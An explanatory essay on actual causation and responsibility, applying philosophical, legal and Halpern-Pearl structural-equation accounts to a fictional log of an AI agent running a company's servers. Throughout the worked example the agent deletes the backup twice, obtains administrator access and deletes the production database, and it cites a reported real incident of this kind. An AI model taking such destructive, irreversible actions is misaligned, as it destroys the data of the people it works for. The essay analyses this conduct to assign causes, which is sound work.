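# Which action caused the harm: formal accounts of causation and responsibility in an autonomous agent's sequence of actions

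## The question and a worked example

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the particular things that brought it about. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study it because they often have to explain a single event, such as a death, a broken window or a lost file. This is harder when one agent acts many times in a row. An autonomous agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out its own actions with little human direction, may do something dangerous, undo it, do other things and then do the dangerous thing again. If harm follows, investigators usually have a log that records the agent's actions in order. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) describes the task as working out which actions in such a history caused an observed effect.

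Some causal claims are general, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes", while others concern particular events, such as "the drought caused the famine". Claims of the second kind are claims of actual causation, which philosophers also call token or singular causation. Either kind can be true without the other, and *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives examples. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not in general cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever drunk one. So an engineer who knows that deleting backups tends to cause data loss does not yet know that a given deletion caused a given loss, since somebody may have restored the backup a minute later.

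An action also differs from the condition it brings about. An agent deletes a file at one point in the log, but the file's absence is a condition that is true or false after each action and may last a minute or forever. Philosophers disagree about whether causes and effects are events, facts or the values of variables. Absences are one reason to prefer facts. If Anna's plant dies because she didn't water it, for example, the cause is hard to describe as an event. The harm in the example below is also an absence. The simplest approach is to treat an effect as a condition, as Khan and colleagues do. They require the effect to be false before the log begins and true when it ends.

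An agent can cause a harm without being responsible for it, because responsibility also depends on what the agent knew, what it was supposed to do and what else it could have done. Criminal law makes a similar distinction. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that when a crime requires a particular result, prosecutors must generally show that the defendant's conduct was both the actual cause and the "legal" or proximate cause of that result.

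Suppose a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if either had watered them, yet most people name only the gardener as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), some philosophers conclude that the Queen's omission was not a cause, because causes have to be departures from what is normal. David Lewis, whose 1973 work set the terms of the modern debate, held that both omissions are causes but that people have no reason to mention the Queen's. On his view, blame explains which causes people mention but doesn't determine what counts as a cause.

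### The server log

The following log is fictional, although OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a broadly similar real incident. An AI agent runs a company's servers. The company keeps its data in a live database and one backup. The agent takes six actions, and the harm is that no copy of the data remains.

| Step | Action | Backup afterwards | Database afterwards | No copy remains |
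|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the backup | gone | present | false |
| 2 | Restore the backup from the live database | present | present | false |
| 3 | Obtain administrator access | present | present | false |
| 4 | Delete the backup again | gone | present | false |
| 5 | Send a routine report | gone | present | false |
| 6 | Delete the database | gone | gone | true |

Some actions have preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible. The agent can delete the backup with its ordinary permissions, but only if the backup exists. It can restore the backup only if the backup is missing and the database still exists. Deleting the database requires administrator access. Sending the report has no preconditions that matter here and does not affect any data.

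### Removing one step at a time

The simplest test for causation is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748 and describes the test as perhaps the most widely used one for actual causation in injury suits. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the method in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

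A criminal sentence can depend on how the law defines causation. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to a man who died with several drugs in his body, and medical experts could not say whether the man would have lived without the heroin. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence where death "results from" the drug sold. The Supreme Court held that Burrage could not receive the enhanced sentence unless the heroin was a but-for cause of the death, at least where it would not have been enough to kill on its own.

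Later actions may depend on the one being tested, so applying the test to a log also requires deciding how to handle them. Here we remove the tested action and any later action that this makes impossible, and leave the rest of the log unchanged. We then check whether any copy of the data survives.

Without step 1, the original backup is still in place at step 2, so there is nothing to restore and step 2 drops out. Step 4 then deletes the original backup, step 6 deletes the database, and the data are still lost, so step 1 fails the test. Without step 2, the backup stays missing after step 1, so step 4 has nothing to delete and drops out, and step 6 destroys the only copy. Step 2 therefore fails as well, which may look odd, since the second deletion could not have happened without the restoration. Leaving out the report at step 5 does not change the outcome.

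The other three steps, 3, 4 and 6, pass. Without step 3, the agent lacks the access it needs for step 6, so the database survives. Without step 4, the restored backup survives. Without step 6, the database is never destroyed.

Step 3 destroyed nothing, but it still counts as a cause under the but-for test. The Court accepted this consequence of the test in *Burrage*. If a baseball team wins 1 to 0 on a home run by its first batter, the victory resulted from the home run, but also from good pitching and the coach's decision to put that batter in the lineup. If the team had won 5 to 2, we would not say that the victory resulted from that home run. In *Bostock*, the Court said the test can be a sweeping standard because events often have several but-for causes.

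Striking out a step is harmless in a made-up log, where every later action is fixed, but a real agent chooses its next action in light of what has already happened. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal partly because it puts the system into circumstances unlike those it normally meets, and partly because a step may matter almost entirely by influencing the agent's later choices. Had the agent never deleted the backup at step 1, it might never have gone back to the backup. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of AI agents, replaces the suspect step with an alternative and runs the later steps again. The strike-out rule is still good enough to show where the but-for test itself fails.

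### A seventh step

Suppose the log also has a step 7, in which the agent wipes the whole disk that held the database and the backup, using a tool that needs no administrator access. The data are already gone, so the wipe destroys nothing, but it changes the result for every step that used to pass.

Without step 3, the agent cannot delete the database at step 6, but the wipe at step 7 still destroys it. Without step 4, the backup lasts until the wipe, as does the database without step 6. Removing step 7 makes no difference because the harm is already complete by then. Steps 1, 2 and 5 fail the test, as they did before. The agent has destroyed all the company's data, but under the test no single action caused the loss.

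This is a case of preemption, in which one action brings about the effect before another that would also have done so. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, though nearly everyone agrees that she broke it. Step 7 corresponds to Billy's throw, because the disk was already empty when it ran. Most theorists treat the judgement that Suzy broke the bottle as a fact that a theory has to fit, though the Stanford entry on the metaphysics of causation names Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens as dissenters.

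The same problem arises in formal work on action sequences. In a two-action log from *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), an agent picks up object C and then object D, and holding either one meets the goal. Under the paper's definition, picking up C is not a cause, because picking up D would have met the goal anyway. The paper acknowledges that some readers will find this counterintuitive, since picking up C achieved the goal.

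Sometimes the log doesn't show the backup plan because the agent never had to use it. Suppose the agent checks the disk after step 6 and would wipe it only if some data had survived. Lewis's own example had this form, with two assassins taking aim and one holding fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. The strike-out rule gives the answer most people want, since the log contains no wipe and step 6 passes. Running the agent again without step 6 is a more realistic test, but it gives the wrong answer, because the agent would then wipe the disk and step 6 would fail.

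Dating the harm more exactly would let steps 3, 4 and 6 pass the test again, but it would also make too many other things causes. If the harm is that no copy remained immediately after step 6, those steps pass whatever the agent did at step 7. Lewis considered a general policy of this sort and rejected it because of the extra causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the death, since the death would otherwise have come at a different time. In the server log, sending the routine report delayed the deletion of the database, so the report would become a cause of the harm if the harm were defined by its exact moment.

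The but-for test fails in a different way under overdetermination, where several actions together bring about an effect that fewer would have produced, and none preempts the others. For example, the agent might mark the disk for erasure in two separate schedules, when a program run at midnight erases every disk with at least one mark. Either mark alone would have been enough, so neither passes the test. In preemption, one action is the cause and the test misses it, whereas here the two marks have an equal claim to be the cause. Lewis thought such cases were poor evidence for or against a theory, because people have no firm judgement about them.

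*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats preemption and overdetermination as the two basic patterns in which testing candidate causes one at a time fails. The boundary between them is open to dispute. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory, as any case where the theory counts something as a cause even though it fails the but-for test. Two theories can therefore classify the same log differently.

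### Two shortcuts

Blaming the last action, without considering hypothetical cases, is unreliable. In the original six-step log, this rule picks step 6, which is at least one of the right answers. But if the agent deletes the database first and sends its report afterwards, the rule picks the report, which did not destroy the data. With the disk wipe added, it picks the wipe, even though the data was already gone. The rule fails in both cases because being last in the log does not show that an action changed anything.

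Blaming every step up to the harm makes the opposite mistake of including too much. It includes the report and, without a limit on how far back to go, the purchase of the servers. Keeping only the conditions that the harm needed still includes too much. A struck match would not light without oxygen, but people name the striking as the cause and treat the oxygen as background. People have long disputed whether that habit reflects a real difference or only the speaker's interests, and an investigator with a log of several thousand entries cannot wait for them to settle it.

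### What the log leaves undecided

The accounts that follow address three questions about the server log. The first is how a later reversal affects an earlier action's status as a cause, since step 2 undid step 1. Khan and colleagues discuss a similar log, in which a power plant's cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. Under the definition they start from, the second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order, because it put the system out of order and nothing later restored it. The repair is also a cause, because a system that is already out of order cannot fail. The first failure is a cause too, because without it there would have been nothing to repair. By the same reasoning, steps 1 and 2 both helped cause the data loss, although both fail the but-for test.

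Does the effect have to last? The backup was missing after step 1, present after step 2 and missing again after step 4, so it went missing twice. The same question can arise about the harm as a whole. PC Gamer reported that the PocketOS incident ended happily thanks to the company's infrastructure provider. If someone recovers the data an hour after step 6, it is unclear whether the agent caused a temporary loss or no loss at all, and the answer may depend on where the log stops.

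Another question is whether the action that completes the harm is special. Step 4 deleted the backup, and step 6 deleted the database, which was the last remaining copy. If the agent had deleted the database first, deleting the backup would have completed the harm, and the damage would have been the same. Courts have long had doctrines about later acts that displace earlier ones. A theory that treats the completing action as special has to explain why the order of two deletions should matter so much, and a theory that doesn't has to explain why almost everyone who reads the log looks at step 6 first.

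## Tests from law and philosophy, up to 2000

Formal accounts of causation inherit definitions that go back to David Hume, who gave two in 1748 in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. Hume argued that nobody ever observes one event making another happen. When one billiard ball strikes another, people see only that the second ball then moves, and they start to speak of cause and effect after seeing many similar pairs. Similarly, a log records that the agent deleted the database and that no copy remained afterwards, but not what connects the two.

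In Hume's first definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In his second, the appearance of a cause always brings its effect to an observer's mind. Hume also restated the first definition "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This restatement is the but-for test, and it is not equivalent to the first definition. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, treated the restatement as a separate theory and built on it.

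When applied to the server log, the first definition gives an answer that depends on how the action is described. Deleting the last copy of the data always causes total loss, but deleting a database does not, because a backup often survives. Step 6 was both, so it is a cause when described as deleting the last copy and not when described as deleting a database. Under the observer definition, the answer depends on the reader, since an experienced administrator expects the loss on reading the entry and a newcomer may not.

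In Lewis's summary, later philosophers in this tradition tried to define a cause more exactly, as any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. Lewis doubted that this definition could distinguish a real cause from a preempted one. In the seven-step log, wiping a disk always leaves it empty, so the wipe belongs to a set of conditions that guarantees the loss, even though the data was already gone.

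### Parts of sufficient sets

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right place. It was part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together but would not have been without it. Mackie called this an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

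Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is the rest of A's set, and Y covers every other sufficient set. People, including investigators, can make a causal claim without being able to list X and Y in full. A claim that A caused P on a particular occasion usually also implies that A and X were both present and that every sufficient set without A was missing at least one condition.

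These additions settle the status of step 1. One set that is enough for the data loss has four members: the agent deletes the backup, nobody restores it, the agent obtains administrator access, and the agent orders the deletion of the database. Step 1 is a necessary part of this set, but step 2 restored the backup, so the set was incomplete and step 1 was not a cause. If the deletion in question is the one at step 4, all four members are present, and steps 3, 4 and 6 are causes. No set needs step 2, because the data are lost just as surely if the backup stays missing. (The set has to contain the order to delete the database. A completed deletion already implies that the agent had access, which would make step 3 redundant.)

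Mackie's account has so far given the same results as the but-for test, but it also offers a way to handle preemption. In one of his cases, a man's condition at 4:00 guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00, but he has an unrelated heart attack at 4:50 and dies of it at 5:00. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it removed a condition that the stroke's set needed, and only the heart attack's set was complete. The wipe at step 7 looks similar, because it can destroy data only if the disk still holds some, and step 6 had removed the last of it. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) argues that this is still the best treatment of preemption, although the account needs drastic revision for other reasons.

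Whether it works for the server log depends on how the investigator states the harm. If the harm is the destruction of the data, the wipe at step 7 contributed nothing. If the harm is that no copy remains at the end of the log, the wipe is enough to produce it, whatever the disk held before. Two sets of conditions are then complete, and the case resembles Mackie's firing squad, in which two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment and each is redundant. Mackie thought that people would hesitate to say that either one caused the death, and that the ordinary concept of cause does not settle such cases.

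Mackie also held that a causal claim is relative to a background, which he called the causal field. Exposure to radiation may be the cause of a man's skin cancer if the question is why he developed it now and not earlier, but it cannot be the cause if the question is why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, obtaining administrator access at step 3 is a cause if the investigator compares the agent's state before and after that step, but it is part of the background if the comparison is with other agents that all had such access from the start.

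Lawyers discuss the version in Wright (1985), *Causation in Tort Law*, a paper on the law of civil wrongs. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the test to Mackie and to the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical one. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, point out that "necessary" is weaker here than in the but-for test, because the condition only has to be necessary for its set to be sufficient, and other sets may be sufficient too. Researchers later wrote formal versions of the NESS test for action logs.

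The difference from Mackie shows in the case of the two erasure schedules, where either mark alone would have led the midnight program to erase the disk. Each mark forms a sufficient set with the program, and that set is not sufficient without the mark, so both marks are causes. Courts likewise hold both people liable when each does enough to bring about a harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

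An earlier version of that Stanford entry records the objection that the NESS test relies on generalizations about which conditions are enough to produce which outcomes, and that reliable ones are mostly confined to inorganic physical processes. Human decisions do not follow settled patterns. A server log contains both kinds of process. Deleting a file removes it, but there may be no rule for determining whether the first deletion was enough to make the agent delete the backup again later. The test is therefore more reliable for the files than for the agent's choices.

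Courts have also repaired the but-for test directly. One repair defines the harm partly by when it happened, but counts as causes only the actions that made it happen sooner. In the seven-step log, that keeps steps 3, 4 and 6 as causes and leaves out the report, which delayed the loss. This is probably the answer most readers would give. The repair fails when one cause overrides another that would have produced the harm at the same moment. Suppose a server receives two deletion orders and carries out only the one from the higher-ranking user. That order seems to be the cause, but the data would have disappeared just as soon without it.

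### Chains of dependence

Lewis abandoned regularities and started from Hume's restatement. He explained statements of the form "if A were true, C would be true" by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. Such a statement is true if some world where A and C both hold is more like the actual world than any world where A holds without C. One actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. A causal chain is a series of events in which each depends causally on the one before, and one event is a cause of another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second.

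On the six-step log, this makes steps 1 and 2 causes of the loss, although both failed the but-for test. Step 2 depended on step 1, step 4 on step 2, and the loss on step 4. Both steps are also causes under Khan and colleagues' definition.

Lewis also held that when we imagine an event away, we should keep the past as it was and let the imagined world diverge from the actual one as late as possible. Without step 4, steps 1 to 3 still happen, and we should not infer that the agent never restored the backup. Events after the change unfold in the usual way, so an agent that skipped step 4 might have deleted the backup a minute later. In this respect, Lewis's test is closer to running the agent again than to deleting a line from the log. The chain from step 1 assumes that the agent would not have made a second attempt.

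Chains of dependence solve some cases of preemption. Suppose the agent has scheduled a disk wipe, but cancels it when ordering the deletion of the database. The loss does not depend on the order, because the wipe would have gone ahead if the agent had not given the order. But the order starts a deletion process, and if that process had failed halfway, the data would have survived because the wipe had already been cancelled. So the loss depends on the process and the process depends on the order, which makes the order a cause of the loss.

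The same method fails for step 7, where the wipe runs whatever happens at step 6. If the deletion had failed at any point, the wipe would still have destroyed the data, so no chain leads from step 6 to the loss. In 2000 Lewis revised the theory, proposing that a cause influences whether, when or how its effect happens. This makes step 6 a cause, but it also gives the report some influence, because the report delayed the loss.

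In Lewis's account, causation is transitive, so if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. He asserted this without much argument, and his solution to preemption depends on it. But it has a strange consequence in the server log. After step 2 the company has a backup because the agent restored it, and the agent restored it because it had been deleted. Under Lewis's account, deleting the backup therefore caused the company to have a backup.

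Critics of transitivity use cases with this structure. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker's survival. It is similarly doubtful that a railway switch causes a train's arrival if it only changes which track the train takes to its station. One possible reply is that Lewis wanted a broad concept of cause, which covers many events that nobody would bother to mention. This reply is more convincing for remote conditions, such as the purchase of the servers, than for a deletion that made no difference to whether a backup existed.

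Some legal theorists take a middle position, that causation comes in degrees and weakens with each link, and so is not fully transitive. Step 1 would then be a lesser cause of the loss than step 6. The *Causation in the Law* entry gives Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon as an extreme case. The crossing may be a necessary condition of someone's reading the entry today, but its causal contribution ended long ago. Without a rate at which causation weakens, though, this view is of little help with a log of six entries.

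### Later acts in the law

Doctrines about later acts are part of proximate cause, the question of whether an act is closely enough connected to the harm for liability. *Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, from a criminal law textbook, defines an intervening cause as an independent but-for cause that begins to operate after the defendant's act. A superseding cause is an intervening cause that relieves the earlier actor of liability.

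The Stanford entry illustrates this with a man who lights the fuse of a bomb beside a prison wall, practically certain that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, but a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. Under standard doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the death, though he foresaw it. A person's later act breaks the causal chain only if it is voluntary, uncoerced and seriously culpable, which usually means intentional. The person must also be a responsible agent whose motive did not come from the defendant. A freakish natural event, such as lightning that relights the fuse, can also break the chain. An existing weakness cannot, so a company's decision to keep only one backup would not excuse whoever deleted it.

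Hart and Honoré gave these rules a theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). They began with conditions that are necessary for the harm, or at least NESS conditions. Among these, they held that only free, informed and voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences could be causes, and they treated the rest as background. Such an act or coincidence is a cause only if no other one comes between it and the harm. Suppose a contractor deletes the backup and an employee, knowing this, deliberately deletes the database. The employee caused the loss, and the contractor's deletion is only background. If the employee believed the backup still existed, the employee's act was not fully informed, and the contractor's deletion may remain a cause.

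Honoré defended the rule as a protection for personal identity. Without such a limit on attribution, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. Critics reply that the criteria are too vague to decide hard cases, and that the condition that best explains a harm may not be the right place to assign responsibility for it. The second objection seems to me stronger for logs, since an investigator who wants to prevent the next loss needs to know about the missing backup, whoever was to blame for the last one.

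Under the older common law, injured people who had themselves been careless could recover nothing. The last clear chance rule restored their claim if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the English case behind the rule, the owner of a donkey tied its forefeet and left it on the road, where a fast-moving wagon ran it over. The owner could still recover damages. On the server log, the company was careless to keep only one backup, but whoever controlled the agent could still have prevented the loss just before step 6. Applying the rule means comparing the two parties' opportunities to avoid the harm, and the earlier carelessness can still count as a cause. Most American states abandoned it as a separate rule when they began to divide damages according to fault.

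Under another test, from the English military case *R v Smith*, a death results from the original wound if the wound is still an "operating and substantial cause" when the victim dies, even if another cause is operating too. The wound is not the cause if it is merely the setting in which the other cause operates. In December 1996 Eugene Tembani shot his girlfriend, Thandi Lamani, in the chest and leg. Hospital staff cleaned the wound and gave her antibiotics, then left her largely unattended for four days while infection spread, and she died two weeks after the shooting. The wound would have killed her without treatment, but a defence expert testified that prompt surgery would have given her a 95% chance of survival. The trial judge applied the *Smith* test and convicted Tembani of murder.

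In *S v Tembani*, Cameron (2006) upheld the conviction for South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal. Cameron held that someone who deliberately inflicts a wound that is likely to kill without treatment is generally liable for the death, even if the victim's care was grossly negligent, unless the victim recovers enough that the wound no longer endangers life. Cameron contrasted this with *S v Mokgethi*, in which a man paralysed by a gunshot recovered well but failed to look after himself and died six months later from infected pressure sores. The *Mokgethi* court reduced the conviction to attempted murder.

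Step 1 in the server log is like the wound in *Mokgethi*, because the restoration at step 2 ended the danger that the first deletion had created. Step 4 is like the wound in *Tembani*, because the second deletion was still operating when the agent deleted the database, with the backup still missing. Both deletions are causes under Lewis's chains, but the operating-cause test separates them by the state of the backup at the time of the loss.

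### When the later act is the agent's own

All these doctrines were developed for cases where a second person, a natural event or the victim also contributed to the harm. In the server log, a single agent deletes the backup and then, two steps later, chooses to delete the database (step 6). Hart and Honoré's criteria describe a kind of act but do not specify who must perform it, so a literal reading makes step 6 the only cause and everything before it background.

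Two reasons support that reading. First, an actor's earlier and later acts can differ in fault. A driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian and then deliberately shoots him should be held responsible for a deliberate killing, and treating the shot as a new cause makes that clear. Second, different people may be responsible for different steps of an AI agent's run, for example if one employee approved deleting the backup and another approved deleting the database. A break at step 6 would then mark where one person's responsibility ended, though liability rules for AI may draw that line elsewhere.

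The purpose of the intervening-cause doctrine suggests that an agent's own later act should not relieve it of responsibility for its earlier one. The criminal law textbook explains that when no further cause follows a defendant's act, there is nobody closer to the harm to whom responsibility could shift. The same is true when the later act is the defendant's own. Honoré's argument from identity does not apply either, since a person's successes and failures remain their own however many choices led to them. The requirement that the later actor's motive be independent of the defendant is also not met if one plan produced both acts.

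The South African case *S v Daniëls* raised a similar question. A man was shot in the chest and would have died within half an hour, but another attacker then shot him in the head and he died at once. Two of the five judges held that the man who fired the first shots was guilty of murder because the attackers shared a common purpose, but said that without it the head wound would have displaced the chest wounds as the cause of death. Two other judges would have held him responsible even without a common purpose, and Cameron treated the general question as still undecided. If a shared purpose can join the acts of two people, a single agent's plan ought to join its own acts. This argument is weaker for an agent that forms no plan until late in the log.

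American cases on earlier acts by the same person do not settle which action caused the harm. *Proximate cause in Michael Moore's 'Act and Crime'* discusses Decina, a driver who knew he had had seizures before, had another at the wheel and killed someone. The court traced the death to his reckless decision to start driving. The paper also discusses Martin, a drunk man whom police officers took to a public place. In the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view, the officers' deliberate act came between Martin's drinking and the offence of being drunk in public. Neither case has the structure of the server log, because the later event in Decina's case was a seizure rather than a choice, and the later act in Martin's case was by other people.

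The operating-cause test avoids the difficulty because it does not depend on who acted later. It can also assign parts of a harm to different actions when the agent only partly reversed the harm. Suppose step 2 had restored half of the backup files. The other half would have been missing from step 1 onwards, so the first deletion would still have been operating when the database was lost and would be a cause of the loss of those files. The deletion at step 4 would be the cause of the loss of the restored half.

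## Structural equations and degrees of responsibility, 2000 to 2016

The results of the NESS test depend on what "sufficient" means. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern illustrates this with a murder. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright held that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea is sufficient for her death without that condition, because she dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act. The disk wipe at step 7 of the server log corresponds to the poison.

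The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach, in which the investigator writes a set of equations describing how each fact in the case depends on the others. Their definition of a cause refers only to those equations. They published the first version in 2001 and updated it in *Causes and Explanations* in 2005. Halpern alone changed it again in 2015.

### Variables and equations

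A causal model describes a case with two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. A context is a particular setting of the exogenous variables.

In the six-step server log, one exogenous variable can stand for whatever led the agent to act as it did, such as its instructions and internal workings. The context then gives five action variables the value 1, meaning that the agent takes the action. They are D1 (delete the backup at step 1), R2 (restore it), A3 (obtain administrator access), D4 (delete the backup again) and D6 (order the deletion of the database). The other variables describe conditions:

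| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Value in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | the backup exists after step 1 | not D1 | 0 |
| B2 | the backup exists after step 2 | B1 or R2 | 1 |
| B4 | the backup exists after step 4 | B2 and not D4 | 0 |
| G | the database is gone after step 6 | A3 and D6 | 1 |
| L | no copy remains | G and not B4 | 1 |

The equations contain no loops, so the context determines every variable's value, and the values can be computed from the top of the table to the bottom. The table has no variable for the routine report at step 5. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so the report cannot be a cause in this model.

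An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting D4 to 0 makes B4 equal to 1 and L equal to 0, so the data survive. Forcing B4 to 1, as if someone had restored the backup by hand after step 4, also saves the data, but D4 stays at 1 because the agent still deleted the backup. Lewis's rule that an imagined change should leave the past as it was follows because an intervention can change only the variables that depend on the one it sets.

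In Halpern and Pearl's account, the equations hold general knowledge, such as the fact that deleting a file removes it. The definition uses this knowledge to find the causes of one particular event. This is their answer to the concern that it is circular to look for causes with a model that already contains causal information.

### The 2015 definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave the simplest of the three versions. Let M be the model, u the context, X = x the candidate cause and φ the effect, where X can be one variable or several. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model given the context, and [Y ← y]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention setting Y to y. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

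- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2: there is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, and another setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If the candidate had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the effect would not have occurred.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

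When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. Otherwise, the investigator holds the variables in W at their actual values and then runs the test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause, so "deleting the database and sending a report" does not count as a cause when deleting the database is enough.

In the six-step log, steps 3, 4 and 6 pass the test when the investigator freezes nothing. Steps 1 and 2 fail whatever the investigator freezes, because the loss disappears only if the backup exists after step 4 or the database survives, and changing D1 or R2 achieves neither.

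### Suzy and Billy

In the rock-throwing case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. The simplest model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = ST or BT. Suzy's and Billy's throws have identical roles in this model, so no definition of causation applied to it alone could count Suzy's throw as a cause without also counting Billy's.

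Halpern and Pearl added two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact. The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw (ST = 1, BT = 1), but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1, BH = 0), which shatters. If BH is held at its actual value of 0 and ST is changed to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If BT is changed to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

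The same method works for the seven-step log if the model includes a variable for whether the wipe at step 7 destroyed the last copy of the data. It did not, so the variable's actual value is 0. With the variable frozen at 0, removing step 3, 4 or 6 saves the data, so those three steps are causes again and the wipe is not. This works even if the harm is simply that no copy remains, the description that caused trouble for Mackie's account.

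Halpern and Pearl argue that, to show which of two things was the cause in a case of preemption, a model must include something that would have been different if the other had been the cause. In a shooting, this might be the side where the bullet entered. In the server log, it might be the wipe's message about how many files it erased. A log that records commands but not their results may contain nothing that distinguishes step 6 from step 7.

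The equation for BH represents the order of the throws, since it lets Billy's rock hit only if Suzy's has not. The definition itself does not refer to order, so if the modeller instead writes BH = BT and SH = (ST and not BH), Billy becomes the cause. Likewise, the numbers in names such as D4 and B4 are only labels, and the log's order affects the result only because the equations follow it.

### Why the definition changed

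The 2001 version allowed the investigator to give the other variables any values, including ones they never had. Suzy's throw was a cause because the bottle's shattering depends on it if Billy does not throw. A second requirement kept the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause. With the candidate cause and the imagined changes in place, the effect had to persist even if other variables went back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH goes back to 0.

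Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this requirement did not rule out. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In the actual events, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because the death depends on it if B shoots and C does not. The 2005 version required the effect to persist even if the investigator made only some of the imagined changes. If only C's action is changed, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

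The next problem was harmless precautions. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The first two versions of the definition made the antidote a cause of survival, since it would have mattered if there had been poison. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either a lightning strike or a dropped match would have been enough to start, and in that case most people are willing to call both the lightning and the match causes. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone were not enough to identify causes, and added a theory of what normally happens.

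The 2015 version deals with this case by allowing variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. The assassin did not use poison, so the antidote alone makes no difference and is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. The change also fixes an odd result about elections. Under the earlier definitions, if candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory, but they are causes if a third candidate was available and received no votes. Under the 2015 definition they are not causes in either election.

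The 2015 definition gives a less natural answer in cases of overdetermination. If the agent marks a disk for erasure in two schedules and either mark is enough, the pair of marks is the cause of the erasure, and neither mark is a cause by itself. Halpern notes that the things people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. The NESS test, which counts each mark as a cause, is closer to ordinary speech. But the 2015 definition distinguishes this case from one where the program needs both marks, in which each mark is a cause by itself.

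Normality is still necessary. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. But the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee if the bodyguard had not added the antidote.

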